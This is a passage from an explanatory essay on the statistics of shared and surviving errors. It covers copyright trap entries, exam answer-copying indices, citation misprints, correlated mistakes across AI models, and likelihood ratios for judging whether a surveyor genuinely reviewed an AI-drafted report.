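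Dun, a credit-reporting agency, relied on a similar comparison in an older case against the publisher of a credit guide to the timber trade. Dun showed that the guide and its own book shared some mistakes and one fictitious item that Dun had inserted as a test. The publisher had more than a million reports on file, and about 16,000 of its 60,000 names were not in Dun's book. The trial judge concluded that the items Dun had picked out as tests were "the bulk of all the items taken". The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding in 1908 and refused an injunction, but left Dun free to sue for damages.

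Whether the errors already found suggest many more depends on how hard the accuser looked. If the landlord opened two references at random and one was made up, there may well be others. If he checked every line of the report and found three errors, there are probably few left. People often assume that many more errors remain, but the judge in Dun's case thought the agency had already found most of what there was to find.

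### From a few errors to a percentage

Financial Information, Inc., the plaintiff in one case, tried to calculate how much Moody's, a larger publisher, had copied from it. The company sold daily cards listing municipal bonds that the issuers had decided to repay early, and its staff took most of the details from newspaper notices. In 1980 it noticed that Moody's tended to repeat its mistakes. It planted a false repayment, which Moody's also printed.

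The Second Circuit's opinion in *Financial Information, Inc. v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (1984) reports that Financial Information then counted its accidental errors and found that Moody's had repeated seven out of ten in 1980 and all eight in 1981. Herbert Robbins, a statistician at Columbia University, testified that Moody's had almost certainly copied at least 40–50% of the cards over the two years. For 1981 alone, he put the figure at 68%, with 95% confidence.

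A simple calculation gives the same result for 1981. Suppose that Moody's copied a fraction *p* of the cards, and that cards with mistakes were as likely to be copied as the rest. The probability that it would repeat all eight mistakes is then *p*⁸. If it copied half the cards, that is 1 in 256. The probability reaches 5% only when *p* is about 69%, so a much lower fraction is hard to reconcile with Moody's repeating all eight mistakes.

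The trial judge would not "make the leap" from eight errors to copying throughout the service. Moody's had shown that its staff read more than two dozen newspapers and monitored four wire services. The judge estimated that Moody's copied 20 to 24 items a year, which Financial Information calculated as 1–2%. The Second Circuit preferred Robbins's estimate of 40–50%, partly because Moody's had called no expert to challenge it.

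Moody's publication schedules gave it a better argument. When the case returned to the appeals court as *Financial Information, Inc. v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (1986), the judges mentioned an exhibit showing that 789 of about 1,400 entries in one year could not have come from the cards. At most 44% could therefore have been copied, which is compatible with Robbins's lower estimate but not with his 68%. If Moody's had copied 44% of the cards at random, the probability of repeating all eight mistakes would be about 1 in 700. So if the exhibit was accurate and applied to 1981, the mistakes were probably not a random sample. Perhaps Financial Information tended to make mistakes on the same notices that Moody's staff had missed and had to take from the cards. Financial Information eventually lost because its cards, like Rural's listings, weren't original enough for copyright.

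If the landlord argued that the surveyor missed three errors out of three and so can't have checked much of the report, he would be making the same assumption as Robbins. He would also be making a mistake that Robbins avoided, which is to count only the errors that survived. Financial Information had a full list of its own errors, including the three from 1980 that Moody's did not repeat. The landlord has only the signed report, so he can't count the errors the surveyor corrected. If the AI's draft had 23 errors and she corrected 20, she missed three out of 23.

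### Accidental and planted errors

A planted error is better evidence of copying than an accidental one because it has no other source. Two mapmakers can independently misspell the same town, but they won't both invent a street called Lye Close. The publisher also knows how many errors it planted and where, so it can count the ones a rival avoided.

Traps have drawbacks, though. Financial Information planted only one error, because its customers were paying for accurate information. The defence in the Lebanon case shows that someone who plants an error may have to answer an accusation that they also put it in the rival's book. Traps also have to be inconspicuous to avoid annoying honest users, which makes them weaker evidence of whether someone checked the material. An employer who plants errors to test reviewers has the same problem, because a careful reviewer may miss an error designed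 to go unnoticed.

Outsiders often can't tell a planted entry, or trap, from an ordinary mistake. Contributors to the OpenStreetMap Wiki describe "paper streets", which a developer includes in the plans for an estate but never builds. Mapmakers who work from the plans show these streets on their maps. One contributor listed two non-existent roads in Sutton Coldfield as a trap, then wondered whether someone had once planned to build them. Two publishers that both worked from the developer's plan can show the same paper street without either copying the other. A publisher that wants to rely on a trap should therefore have a dated record of planting it.

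Searching for similarities without checking the original sources carries the same risk. Easterday listed 804 similarities between Alexandria's maps and the 1993 Franklin atlas, mostly in how roads lined up, but he didn't consult the county tax maps. Judge Gawthrop found that Franklin had also used those tax maps to some extent, so some of the similarities may have come from them.

A reviewer can also miss an error because the records she checks contain it, just as a mapmaker can copy a paper street from an official map. Suppose the AI's draft says the landlord's flats date from 1962, when they actually date from 1967. The surveyor checks the council's records, which also say 1962, so the error is still in the report when she signs it. The landlord should look at those records himself before he counts the date among the things she missed.

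## Counting repeated mistakes in exams and citations

Judges in copyright cases decided by eye how many shared mistakes were too many to be a coincidence, whereas organisations that run multiple-choice exams use statistics. When two candidates give many of the same answers, the organisation can use everyone else's answers to estimate how often two people agree without copying, then measure how far this pair exceeds that rate.

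The same calculation applies to the surveyor's damp photographs. She repeated all six of the AI's wrong grades, and to judge whether that is suspicious, we need to know how often surveyors who had never seen those grades would have given the same ones.

### Two measures of agreement

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has used a measure called the K-index on part of the SAT, a university entrance exam. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) describes it as a way to judge how unusual it is for two candidates to share as many wrong answers as they do. Shared correct answers don't count, for the same reason that manuscript editors ignore correct readings.

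In a simplified version, Ben got 12 questions wrong, and Anna chose the same wrong option on nine of them. Other candidates with Anna's score match each of Ben's wrong answers about a quarter of the time. If the matches are independent, the probability of nine or more by chance is about 1 in 2,550. Holland found that the real index tends to overstate the probability of a chance match, which favours the accused.

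The K-index can't detect copying from someone who made no mistakes. If Ben's answers were all correct, Anna could copy his whole paper and share no wrong answers with him. Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, found that the index rarely catches substantial copying even when the source made a fair number of mistakes. Detecting whether a reviewer copied an AI's answers gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI gets only one grade wrong in forty, the surveyor could copy all forty and share a single mistake with it.

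Omega, which the psychometrician James Wollack devised, counts every matching answer, right or wrong. It takes the number of matches, subtracts the number we would expect without copying, and divides by the amount that luck usually adds or removes:

ω = (*M* − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

*M* is the number of questions on which Anna and Ben gave the same answer, counted from their answer sheets. πᵢ is the probability that Anna, working alone, would choose Ben's answer to question *i*. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches, assuming that one match doesn't make the next more likely.

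Each πᵢ has to come from a statistical model of how candidates choose answers. In the model used for omega, every option has two numbers, one for its general popularity and one for how its popularity changes with ability. The exam board estimates these from everyone's answers, then estimates Anna's ability from her own. Weak candidates should choose tempting wrong options more often than strong candidates do, so the model predicts that two weak candidates will share more of those mistakes.

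Suppose the exam has 40 questions and Anna has an even chance of matching Ben on each. We would expect 20 matches, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they match on 32, omega is 3.8, which would happen by luck in roughly one innocent pair in ten thousand. But if the true chance of a match were 65% per question, we would expect 26 matches, and omega would be only 2, a much less unusual result.

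### Testing omega on pairs who could not have copied

Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, tested how reliable such indices are, using 12 national exams that Colombian 5th and 9th graders took in 2009. For each exam, they picked 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. Any pair that an index flagged was therefore a false positive. They then replaced some of one pupil's answers with the other's to see how much copying each index would detect.

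They compared eight versions of two indices, omega and gamma, which estimates the probabilities more simply. They did not include the K-index. They set each version to flag 1 innocent pair in 1,000. The worst version of gamma flagged between 1.7 and 2.6 per 1,000, depending on the exam, so a board relying on it would have accused about twice as many innocent pupils as it expected. The best version of omega flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 and caught the most copying of any index that stayed close to the intended rate.

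This version treats the source's answers as fixed and tests whether the other pupil would have matched them without copying. It can therefore suggest that Anna copied from Ben without suggesting the reverse. That suits a review because the AI's grades existed before the surveyor saw the photographs.

Romero and colleagues also ran the index on pupils who sat exams in the same room. In May everyone in the room took the same subject at the same time, but in October only a third did, which left fewer people to copy from. The share of flagged pairs was much lower in October on most exams. We would expect this if the index detects real copying, although different schools sat the exams in the two months.

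### The cost of searching everyone

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to each pair of candidates. An exam with 1,000 candidates has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so if nobody copied and the board tests every pair, it should expect to flag about 500. With the version of omega that Romero and colleagues recommend, the board would test each pair in both directions and get about 1,000 false flags.

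The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag at 1 in 1,000, the board would flag a pair only if the probability of its agreement was below about 1 in 500 million. In the 40-question example, Anna and Ben would need about 39 matches instead of 30 to be flagged, so almost anyone who copied only part of a paper would go undetected. According to Lewis and Thayer, ETS has based its K-index value on this kind of correction since autumn 1996.

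If an invigilator saw Anna looking at Ben's paper, the board has one pair to test, and 30 matches would pass the 1-in-1,000 threshold. This works because the suspicion came from something other than the matches. If the board picked Anna out because she had the most matches, it has already searched all 499,500 pairs and can't treat hers as the only pair tested.

An employer that makes many comparisons should also expect some false flags. A firm with 200 surveyors who each grade one batch of photographs a week would compare 10,400 batches with the AI's grades in a year. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000, it should expect about ten false flags. The share of its flags that are false also depends on how common nominal reviews are at the firm. A landlord with a separate reason to doubt one surveyor, such as a witness who saw her sign the grades without opening the photographs, would make only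 one comparison.

Romero and colleagues use a less severe correction from the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, though Romero's paper calls it a Bonferroni correction. It limits the share of flags that are false rather than trying to prevent every false flag, so it misses fewer copiers. It also assumes that one pupil's decision not to copy is unrelated to another's, which is doubtful in a badly supervised room.

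How strictly to flag people depends on what happens to them afterwards. ICFES, the agency that runs the Colombian exams, makes a whole room resit the exam under closer supervision if the index flags more than 60% of the pupils in it. ICFES does not use the index to convict individuals, so an honest pupil may lose a morning but is not accused of cheating. A firm could similarly have a second surveyor grade the photographs in a flagged batch.

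### Estimating how many citers copied

Repeated mistakes can also show how common copying is in a large group, without identifying everyone who copied. The engineers Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to measure copying this way in the reference lists of scientific papers. A reference usually gives a volume, a page number and a year. If dozens of scientists give the same wrong page for the same article, most of them probably copied it from one another.

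In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) examine citations of a famous physics paper from 1973. By late 2002 the paper had 4,301 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and the most common appeared 78 times.

The goal is to estimate *R*, the share of citers who consulted the original. The 196 citations with misprints contain 45 distinct misprints. Someone must have made each one first, so 45 citers made a new mistake and the other 151 repeated an old one. If all of the 45 and none of the 151 had consulted the original, *R* among these 196 citers would be 45/196, or about 0.23.

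But people can mistype a reference while copying it, so there is no good reason to assume that all 45 had seen the original. A second argument avoids that assumption. Each misprint was repeated 151/45 = 3.4 times on average. Someone copying a reference doesn't know whether it is correct, so correct references should spread at the same rate. Each reference taken from the original would then lead to about 3.4 copies. That means one in every 4.4 references came from the original, which is 0.23, the same figure as before.

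A small correction remains. Some copyists introduce a fresh misprint, and the count treats these as new mistakes when they are copies too. With *N* for the number of citations, *T* for all misprints and *D* for the distinct ones, the corrected formula is:

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

For the 1973 paper this gives 0.22. Across the twelve papers they studied, *R* ranged from 0.11 to 0.58. Much of that spread may be chance, because when they simulated all twelve papers with *R* set to 0.2, none of the real misprint totals was very unusual. The formula assumes the pattern of misprints has had time to settle. When they allowed for the limited number of citations, their estimate for the 1973 paper fell to 0.17 by one method and 0.15 by another.

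Other problems would push the estimate up. *Read before you cite!*, their first paper on the subject, puts the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint at 1 in 10,000, because it assumes that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit allows 10,000 misprints. It allows 36, since each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Two people who each get one digit wrong could easily make the same mistake, especially if some slips are more common than others. A scientist may also repeat her own misprint in several articles. Some of the 151 repeats may therefore not be copies of anyone else's reference. It is still very hard to see how 78 people could have made the same mistake independently.

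### Copied but perhaps read

The main objection to this work is that copying a reference doesn't prove the paper was unread. A physicist might read an article, then six months later copy its details from a colleague's reference list into her own paper, along with any misprint.

Simkin and Roychowdhury first replied that it must be rare for someone who has read the original to copy the reference from another paper's list. Before the internet, typing a reference from the original took no more effort than copying it, so a person with the original in hand had little reason to copy. Anyone who found the article by following a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury also define a "reader" generously, as anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-used database, when compiling the reference list.

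Under this definition, someone who only glanced at an article's first page counts as a reader, while a physicist who read the article closely in March but copied its citation from another paper in September counts as a non-reader.

*Theory of citing* returns to the objection that someone who copies a citation may still have read the cited paper. It calls it "most natural to assume" that the copier did not read it, but concedes that this "cannot be rigorously proved". It then appeals to Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than necessary, and asks critics to support other explanations with data instead of anecdotes.

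That reasoning is good enough for choosing a working hypothesis, but too weak to support an accusation against anyone. The misprints are good evidence of where people got their references, but they don't show what else those people did. Inferring that someone who copied a reference hadn't read the article relies on a guess about how scientists work. Simkin and Roychowdhury could have tested that guess by asking some of the 151 whether they owned a copy of the article, or by checking their papers for signs that they had understood it.

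The surveyor could raise the same objection. Suppose the AI's draft cites a real paper on damp but gives page 118 when the passage is on page 181. She opens the paper, finds the passage, confirms that it supports the report, and leaves the page number unchanged. Her signed report repeats the AI's mistake even though she checked the source. If the paper didn't exist, she couldn't claim to have read it.

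Even if we accept their estimate in full, we can't use it to identify who read the paper. It implies that more than three-quarters of all citers copied, including most of the roughly 4,100 whose references were correct. The 151 who repeated a misprint are just the ones whose copying we can detect. A firm that used this method might learn that most of its reviewers rely heavily on the AI's draft, but it would be unfair to discipline only those who happened to review drafts with mistakes in them.

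### How often separate AI models make the same mistake

Any of these calculations can go wrong if two people are more likely to make the same mistake independently than we assumed. Researchers recently measured this for AI models and found that models answering the same questions, without seeing each other's answers, agree on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of four-option questions, answered by 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when different companies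 made them.

Two models, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. An exam board would conclude that one had copied the other or that both had used a common source. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

Picking at random is too low a baseline, however, because models favour some options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 chose option D much less than a quarter of the time, even when the options were shuffled. Two models that both avoid D will match more often on the other letters. To allow for this, Ding kept each model's wrong answers but shuffled which questions they belonged to, then counted how many still matched. By this baseline, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models should have shared 27% to 38% of their wrong answers. They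 shared 50% to 71%, though each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions.

The same shuffle would be useful for the surveyor's grades, because she and the AI will share some wrong grades if both tend to choose "moderate" when unsure. But sharing more wrong grades than the shuffled baseline wouldn't show that she copied. Ding's models also exceeded the baseline, and they had no access to each other's answers.

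More recent models are at least as alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The frontier models they tested shared far fewer errors with small, weaker models than with one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

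Some shared mistakes come from the questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Among the ten hardest questions, they found two that relied on a document nobody had given the models, one that depended on a recent court ruling, and one with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

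The strength of the evidence from a shared mistake also depends on how many answers were possible. When the answer to a maths problem was a whole number from 0 to 999, Ding found that a model's wrong answers were often scattered rather than concentrated on one number. Two people who independently get a repair cost wrong are unlikely to arrive at the same figure, so a shared wrong figure is much stronger evidence than a shared wrong grade on a four-point scale. With only two possible answers, such as approve or reject, everyone who gets an item wrong gives the same wrong answer.

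For two-answer tasks, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for how often two judges will both be wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of items they both get wrong is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap we would expect if their errors were unrelated, and the second is what the correlation adds. Suppose an AI wrongly passes or fails 10 photographs in 100, and the surveyor, working alone, would also get 10 wrong. With no correlation, they would share one error. With a correlation of 0.2 they would share about three, and with 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for their three frontier judges, about six. A landlord who assumed no correlation would expect one shared error, see six, and wrongly conclude that the surveyor had copied the AI.

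The formula also helps explain why a second AI is a weaker check than it seems. The paper tested pairs of models, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Choosing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

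### When a reviewer repeats the AI's mistakes

People and models also make the same mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each already answered by at least 50 students. When a model got one wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately instead of showing the models a lettered list, the figure fell to 39–44%. The models were fairly small and are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for larger or newer ones.

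*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests where some of the likeness comes from. It compares three models with the human forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the humans already tended to err in the same subject areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five areas), so they can't have got this from ChatGPT. Spiro thinks the models picked up human biases from their training text. The two would then be like manuscripts that share a mistake because both descend from the same older copy.

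He also looked for signs that forecasters began copying models after ChatGPT appeared. Their forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. He found no significant effect beyond that, although his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

To judge the surveyor's six shared mistakes, we need figures from other surveyors who graded the same photographs. The right comparison group depends on the accusation. Exam boards compare a candidate with people who worked alone, because candidates have to work alone. The surveyor had the AI's grades and was allowed to use them. Comparing her with people who never saw those grades can show that the AI influenced her, but not that she skipped the photographs, because automation bias can influence even someone who examines every one.

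To show that the surveyor skipped the check, the landlord should compare her with surveyors who see the AI's grades and examine every photograph, rather than with surveyors who work alone. Suppose surveyors working alone would give the AI's wrong grade 10% of the time on each of the six photographs, while careful reviewers who see that grade accept it 50% of the time. The probability of repeating all six errors is one in a million for the first group and 1 in 64 for the second. The second probability is higher still if some careful reviewers trust the AI more than others. The first figure would look damning in a complaint, but the landlord needs the second to judge whether she looked at the photographs.

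Six mistakes are also very few. To collect more, someone must grade more photographs independently and find where the AI was wrong, which takes much of the work the AI was meant to save. Zhang and colleagues' method for crowd workers avoids this grading, but it needs labels from a model that makes mistakes similar to those of the model a worker copied. In their tests, the human answers were reliably more alike than the models' answers when the labels came from the same model the worker would have used. Even then, independent answers from the models usually stayed somewhat correlated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching the subtler cheats may require checking many answers against the truth.

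## Calculating what a surviving error says about the review

The likelihood ratio for a surviving error depends mainly on how often genuine reviewers would have caught it. The arithmetic is simple, but an accuser can easily start from wrong assumptions.

### The ratio for one error

If nobody checks the AI's draft, an error in it will almost always reach the signed version. Someone in the office might retype the paragraph and lose the error by accident, but that is rare enough to ignore for now. If the surveyor does a genuine review, she catches the error with probability *d*, the detection rate, so it survives with probability 1 − *d*. An unchecked error survives with a probability close to 1, so the likelihood ratio is:

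LR = 1 / (1 − *d*)

The ratio is 1 for an error that genuine reviewers never catch, 2 for one they catch half the time and 50 for one they catch 98% of the time.

Real detection rates vary almost as widely. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If that means reviewers removed about seven errors in eight, each survivor has a ratio of about 8. In the trial described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors inserted in the first test paper, or 28.7%, which gives each survivor a ratio of only 1.4.

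Doctors checking AI drafts came close to the *BMJ* figure. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors each received 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so a surviving error in that simulation has a ratio of about 1.5.

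### Nine errors that all survive

Suppose the surveyor signs another report, and her firm has kept the AI's draft. All nine serious errors in the draft are still in the signed version. Nobody has measured how many such errors surveyors catch, so in this example *d* is set to the *BMJ* figure of 0.287. The calculation is the author's own, not a result from the trial.

One surviving error has a ratio of 1/0.713, or 1.4, which alone should hardly change anyone's opinion of the surveyor. But if the errors are independent, meaning that missing one doesn't make her any more likely to miss another, we can multiply their ratios, and nine errors give a combined ratio of about 21. A genuine reviewer would miss all nine only 4.8% of the time.

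That looks like strong evidence, and most of its strength comes from the multiplication.

### When one miss makes another more likely

Multiplying the probabilities of events that aren't independent has contributed to at least one wrongful conviction. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was about 1 in 8,500, and he squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. But whatever made one brother vulnerable could have affected the other. Britain's Royal Statistical Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor about the use of statistics in her case.

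A reviewer's misses are likely to be related in a similar way. If the surveyor was tired, new to the job, or reading on her phone, that would affect her chance of catching each of the nine errors.

The *BMJ* data show this happening. If finds were independent, the number of errors each reviewer found would have a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.287 × 0.713), or 1.36. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) gives the actual figure as 1.9, so more reviewers than expected found very few errors or a lot of them. Schroter and colleagues report that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, against fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. The second group also found fewer errors overall. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that people who later dropped out of the trial had found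 fewer major errors in the first paper than those who stayed, 2.11 against 2.67.

A beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each reviewer her own detection rate. The rates average 0.287, and a correlation, ρ, controls how far they spread. The variance of the number of errors found is then:

variance = *nd*(1 − *d*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With nine errors, the part before the bracket is 1.84. The observed variance is 1.9², or 3.61, so the bracket must be about 1.96 and ρ about 0.12.

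In this model, every miss makes it more likely that the reviewer is one of the weaker ones. She has a 71% chance of missing the first error. If she misses it, she has a 75% chance of missing the second, and if she misses the first eight, she has an 86% chance of missing the ninth. After *i* misses, the probability of another is (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*), where *a* = *d*(1 − ρ)/ρ, about 2.1, and *b* = (1 − *d*)(1 − ρ)/ρ, about 5.2.

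Multiplying the nine probabilities gives 14%, so about one genuine reviewer in seven would miss all nine errors. The combined ratio for the nine errors falls from 21 to about 7, which is less than the ratio of roughly 8 for a single surviving error in the speech-recognition notes. The first error still has a ratio of 1.4, but the ninth multiplies the combined ratio by only 1.16.

The gap widens as the list of errors gets longer. Twenty surviving errors would have a ratio of about 860 if they were independent, but only about 23 under the fitted model. A correlation estimated from nine errors may not hold for twenty, but a landlord who triples the length of his list still strengthens his case by much less than independence would imply.

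An earlier *BMJ* experiment provides a rough check on the model. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, said in a talk reported by Times Higher Education that staff had put eight errors into a short paper and sent it to 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, and 20% found none. If each error had a 25% chance of being found, independently of the others, we would expect only 10% to find none. With the correlation of 0.12 from the later trial, we would expect 21%, very close to the reported 20%.

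The model fits the best reviewers less well. It predicts that about 3% would find six or more errors, but nobody found more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers, and the letters she and Wells wrote in reply to Smith suggest a reason. She listed three fatal flaws and went back to her day job. She had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked her to.

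So the *BMJ* detection rates measure what reviewers reported, and some of them probably noticed more. A surveyor has less reason to stop at three errors, because she has to fix the report rather than just reject it. But stopping early can't explain why a fifth of the reviewers reported no errors. That fifth is the most useful number in either experiment for a case where every error survives, and it implies a ratio of about 5 for eight errors.

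This may favor the surveyor too much. Some of the people who found nothing may have barely opened the paper, in which case their reviews were nominal too. Removing them from the comparison would leave fewer genuine reviewers who missed everything, which would raise the ratio. We can't tell how many there were without another record of what they did.

### Errors that the surveyor corrected

A corrected error counts in the surveyor's favour, often more strongly than a surviving error counts against her. If genuine reviewers correct a serious error with probability *d*, and the error disappears without a genuine review with probability *e*, the ratio for a corrected error is *e*/*d*.

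Suppose *e* is 2%, because a colleague or a piece of software occasionally fixes a serious error. The ratio is then 0.02/0.287, or 0.07, so the correction is about 14 times more probable if she genuinely reviewed the output than if she did not.

Suppose instead that the surveyor corrected one of the nine errors and left eight. The landlord has only the signed report, so he counts eight surviving errors and gets a ratio of about 6 against a genuine review, even after allowing for the correlation. When her firm produces the draft, the correction can be counted too, and the ratio for all nine errors falls to about 0.8. That slightly favours a genuine review, even though she missed eight serious errors.

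The result is sensitive to *e*. If software would have fixed one serious error in ten anyway, the ratio rises to about 2. So a spelling correction is almost no evidence that she reviewed the output, but a repair cost that she changed to match a builder's quotation is strong evidence.

Some firms could already do this calculation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used a New York health system's audit logs to study how 75 healthcare professionals handled AI drafts of messages to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists edit distance, which measures how much someone changed a draft before sending it, as a common metric in such research. But edit distance is a poor substitute for a count of corrections, because a doctor can soften the tone of every sentence and still leave a wrong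 dose, or fix the dose by changing one digit.

The simulation with 20 doctors shows that reviewers can edit a draft without correcting its error. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to fix each error properly. For each faulty draft, at least four doctors must therefore have changed something without properly fixing the error. Their edits are reasonable evidence that they read the draft, but someone who looked only at the surviving errors would group them with the doctors who sent it unchanged.

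### Errors that the accuser went looking for

The landlord also decides where to look and what to put on his list. Statisticians have studied this problem in criminal cases against nurses, which usually start with a run of unexpected deaths on a ward. In most murder trials, it is clear that somebody killed the victim. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that investigators in these nurse cases must also ask whether there was a crime at all. The landlord is in a similar position, since errors also turn up in reports that people have checked properly.

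Gill (2026), in *There to care; not to kill*, describes what can happen once investigators suspect a nurse. They go back over past events and find reasons to call an event suspicious if she was present, but they don't search for events that happened when she was away. Gill is not neutral, since he has worked on the defence side in several of these cases and campaigns for a retrial in another, but the statistical point doesn't depend on who was guilty.

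Suppose the landlord complains, and the surveyor's firm checks her last 50 reports line by line. It finds 60 errors and dismisses her. It hasn't checked anyone else's reports, so it doesn't know whether 60 is a lot.

The remedies that Gill lists from the 2022 report include investigators who are independent of both the suspect and the employer, and experts who know only what they need to about the case. The firm could apply both by mixing her reports with her colleagues', removing the names, and asking an outside surveyor to mark the errors in all of them. If every surveyor at the firm leaves about 60 errors, the firm has a problem with its drafts or its workload, and no particular reason to think she skipped her checks.

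### The base rate and the prosecutor's fallacy

To calculate how likely it is that the surveyor skipped her review, we have to combine the likelihood ratio with a base rate. Suppose 10% of reviews at her firm are nominal. Out of 1,000 reviews of drafts like hers, 100 are nominal and 900 are genuine. All nine errors survive in every nominal review and in about one in seven of the genuine ones, which is 129. So 229 reports would have all nine errors, and only 100 of those, or 44%, would have had a nominal review. If the firm accused all 229 surveyors, most of the accusations would be false.

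The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a nominal review start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by a ratio of 7 makes them 7 to 9, or 44%. A ratio of 21, calculated by assuming independence, would give 70%, and a ratio of 50 would give 85%. The ratio for nine surviving errors would be nearly 50 if genuine reviewers caught half of such errors instead of 29% and the correlation stayed the same.

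The probability that she didn't do a genuine review is 44%, but the landlord might put it at 86%. He would do so if he learned that a genuine reviewer would miss all nine errors only 14% of the time, and concluded that there is only a 14% chance that she did a genuine review. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability that a genuine reviewer would miss the errors with the probability that the review was genuine, given that the errors were missed.

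A higher ratio doesn't remove the fallacy. With a ratio of 50, genuine reviewers would miss everything 2% of the time, so the landlord would be 98% sure when he should be 85% sure. The 1 in 73 million figure in Sally Clark's trial could easily have led jurors to make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Even if the figure had been correct, it would have been the chance of two such deaths in an innocent family, not the chance that she was innocent. To work out the chance that she was innocent, the jury would also have needed to know how rarely mothers murder two babies.

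The following table gives the probability that the review was nominal for a range of base rates:

| Base rate | Ratio of 7 | Ratio of 21 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 18% | 34% |
| 10% | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| 24% | 69% | 87% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

With a likelihood ratio of 7, the resulting probability ranges from 7% to 88% depending on the base rate, so the landlord and the surveyor could agree about every error and still reach opposite conclusions if they assume different base rates.

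### How often people check

Surveys don't narrow the base rate much. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey that asked a representative sample of Americans whether they checked what AI gave them. Of 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including only 13% who said they "always" checked, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

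The base rate of nominal reviewers in this survey is 24% if the term means people who rarely or never check, and 87% if it means anyone who doesn't always check. With a likelihood ratio of 7, the probability that a review with nine surviving errors was nominal would be 69% on the first definition and 98% on the second. The second definition is too harsh, because people answered in their own words and many of the 28% who just said yes may check every time.

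None of these people were describing a review they had signed. Several said they didn't check because they used AI for fun. Others checked because their employer required it, and one always checked "as I am responsible for the results". Professionals who sign reports probably check more often than the public, though they also have more reason, when asked, to exaggerate how often they check.

*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI to write up their consultations, is closer to the surveyor's situation. In the survey, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documents the software produced, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. Some of the 16% may be careful reviewers rather than nominal ones, since 44% of the GPs said they found errors in 10–30% of documents. A GP who corrects one document in ten may be catching every error if the software makes mistakes in only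 one in ten.

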